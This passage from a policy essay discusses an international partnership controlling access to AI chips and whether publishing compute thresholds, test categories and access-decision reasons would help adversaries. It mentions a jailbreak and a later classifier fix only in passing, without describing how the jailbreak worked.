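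Belfield argues that chips are a better chokepoint than nuclear equipment. Each type of dual-use good on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But Belfield's plan assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for it.

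Under these proposals, the member governments would decide who got chips, and the partnership would control the models it trained. The United States would probably have the most influence because it would lead the project. Belfield expects such a partnership to be more legitimate than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. But building the institutions could take years or decades, and the guarded sites would make independent study harder.

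The strongest objection to a joint project is that it could replace several competing developers with one. A customer refused by Anthropic today can try OpenAI, but a country refused by the partnership might have no alternative except China. Allies also have new reason to doubt American leadership, because the June order cut off Britain's AI testers. Allies would need a vote on refusals and a guaranteed share of computing power. The nuclear treaty that Belfield uses as a model includes a promise that members will have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI version would need a promise that Washington couldn't withdraw by letter.

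### Would published thresholds help adversaries?

All these proposals require someone to state the limits, so they face the same objection as publishing the US benchmark, that developers could aim just below a limit and attackers could learn what officials fear.

Whether publishing access rules creates a security risk depends on what agencies publish. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the FRONTIER Act would use 10<sup>26</sup>. Knowing either number wouldn't help anyone attack a power grid. Test questions are more sensitive, but an agency can keep them secret while publishing which kinds of capability it tests, who makes the decisions and how to appeal them. If a threshold itself has to stay secret, a judge can examine it in private, as American judges have done with foreign-intelligence surveillance since 1978.

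Some developers will still try to stay below a published limit. If the limit measures danger well, they will do so by building less dangerous models, which is the purpose of the rule. Keeping the limit secret would make any flaws in it harder to find, because outside experts couldn't point them out.

Secret limits also make it easier for officials to change a review's purpose. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout welcomes the voluntary approach but warns that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". Officials might, for example, use it to press developers about lawful content. A published limit would make such a change easier to notice.

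Publishing the reasons for an access decision requires more care than publishing thresholds. If Lutnick had published the details of Amazon's jailbreak on June 12, he would have shown attackers how to copy it. That risk justified delaying publication, but not withholding the details permanently. By July 1 Anthropic's new classifier had removed much of the danger, yet the government still hasn't published its evidence.
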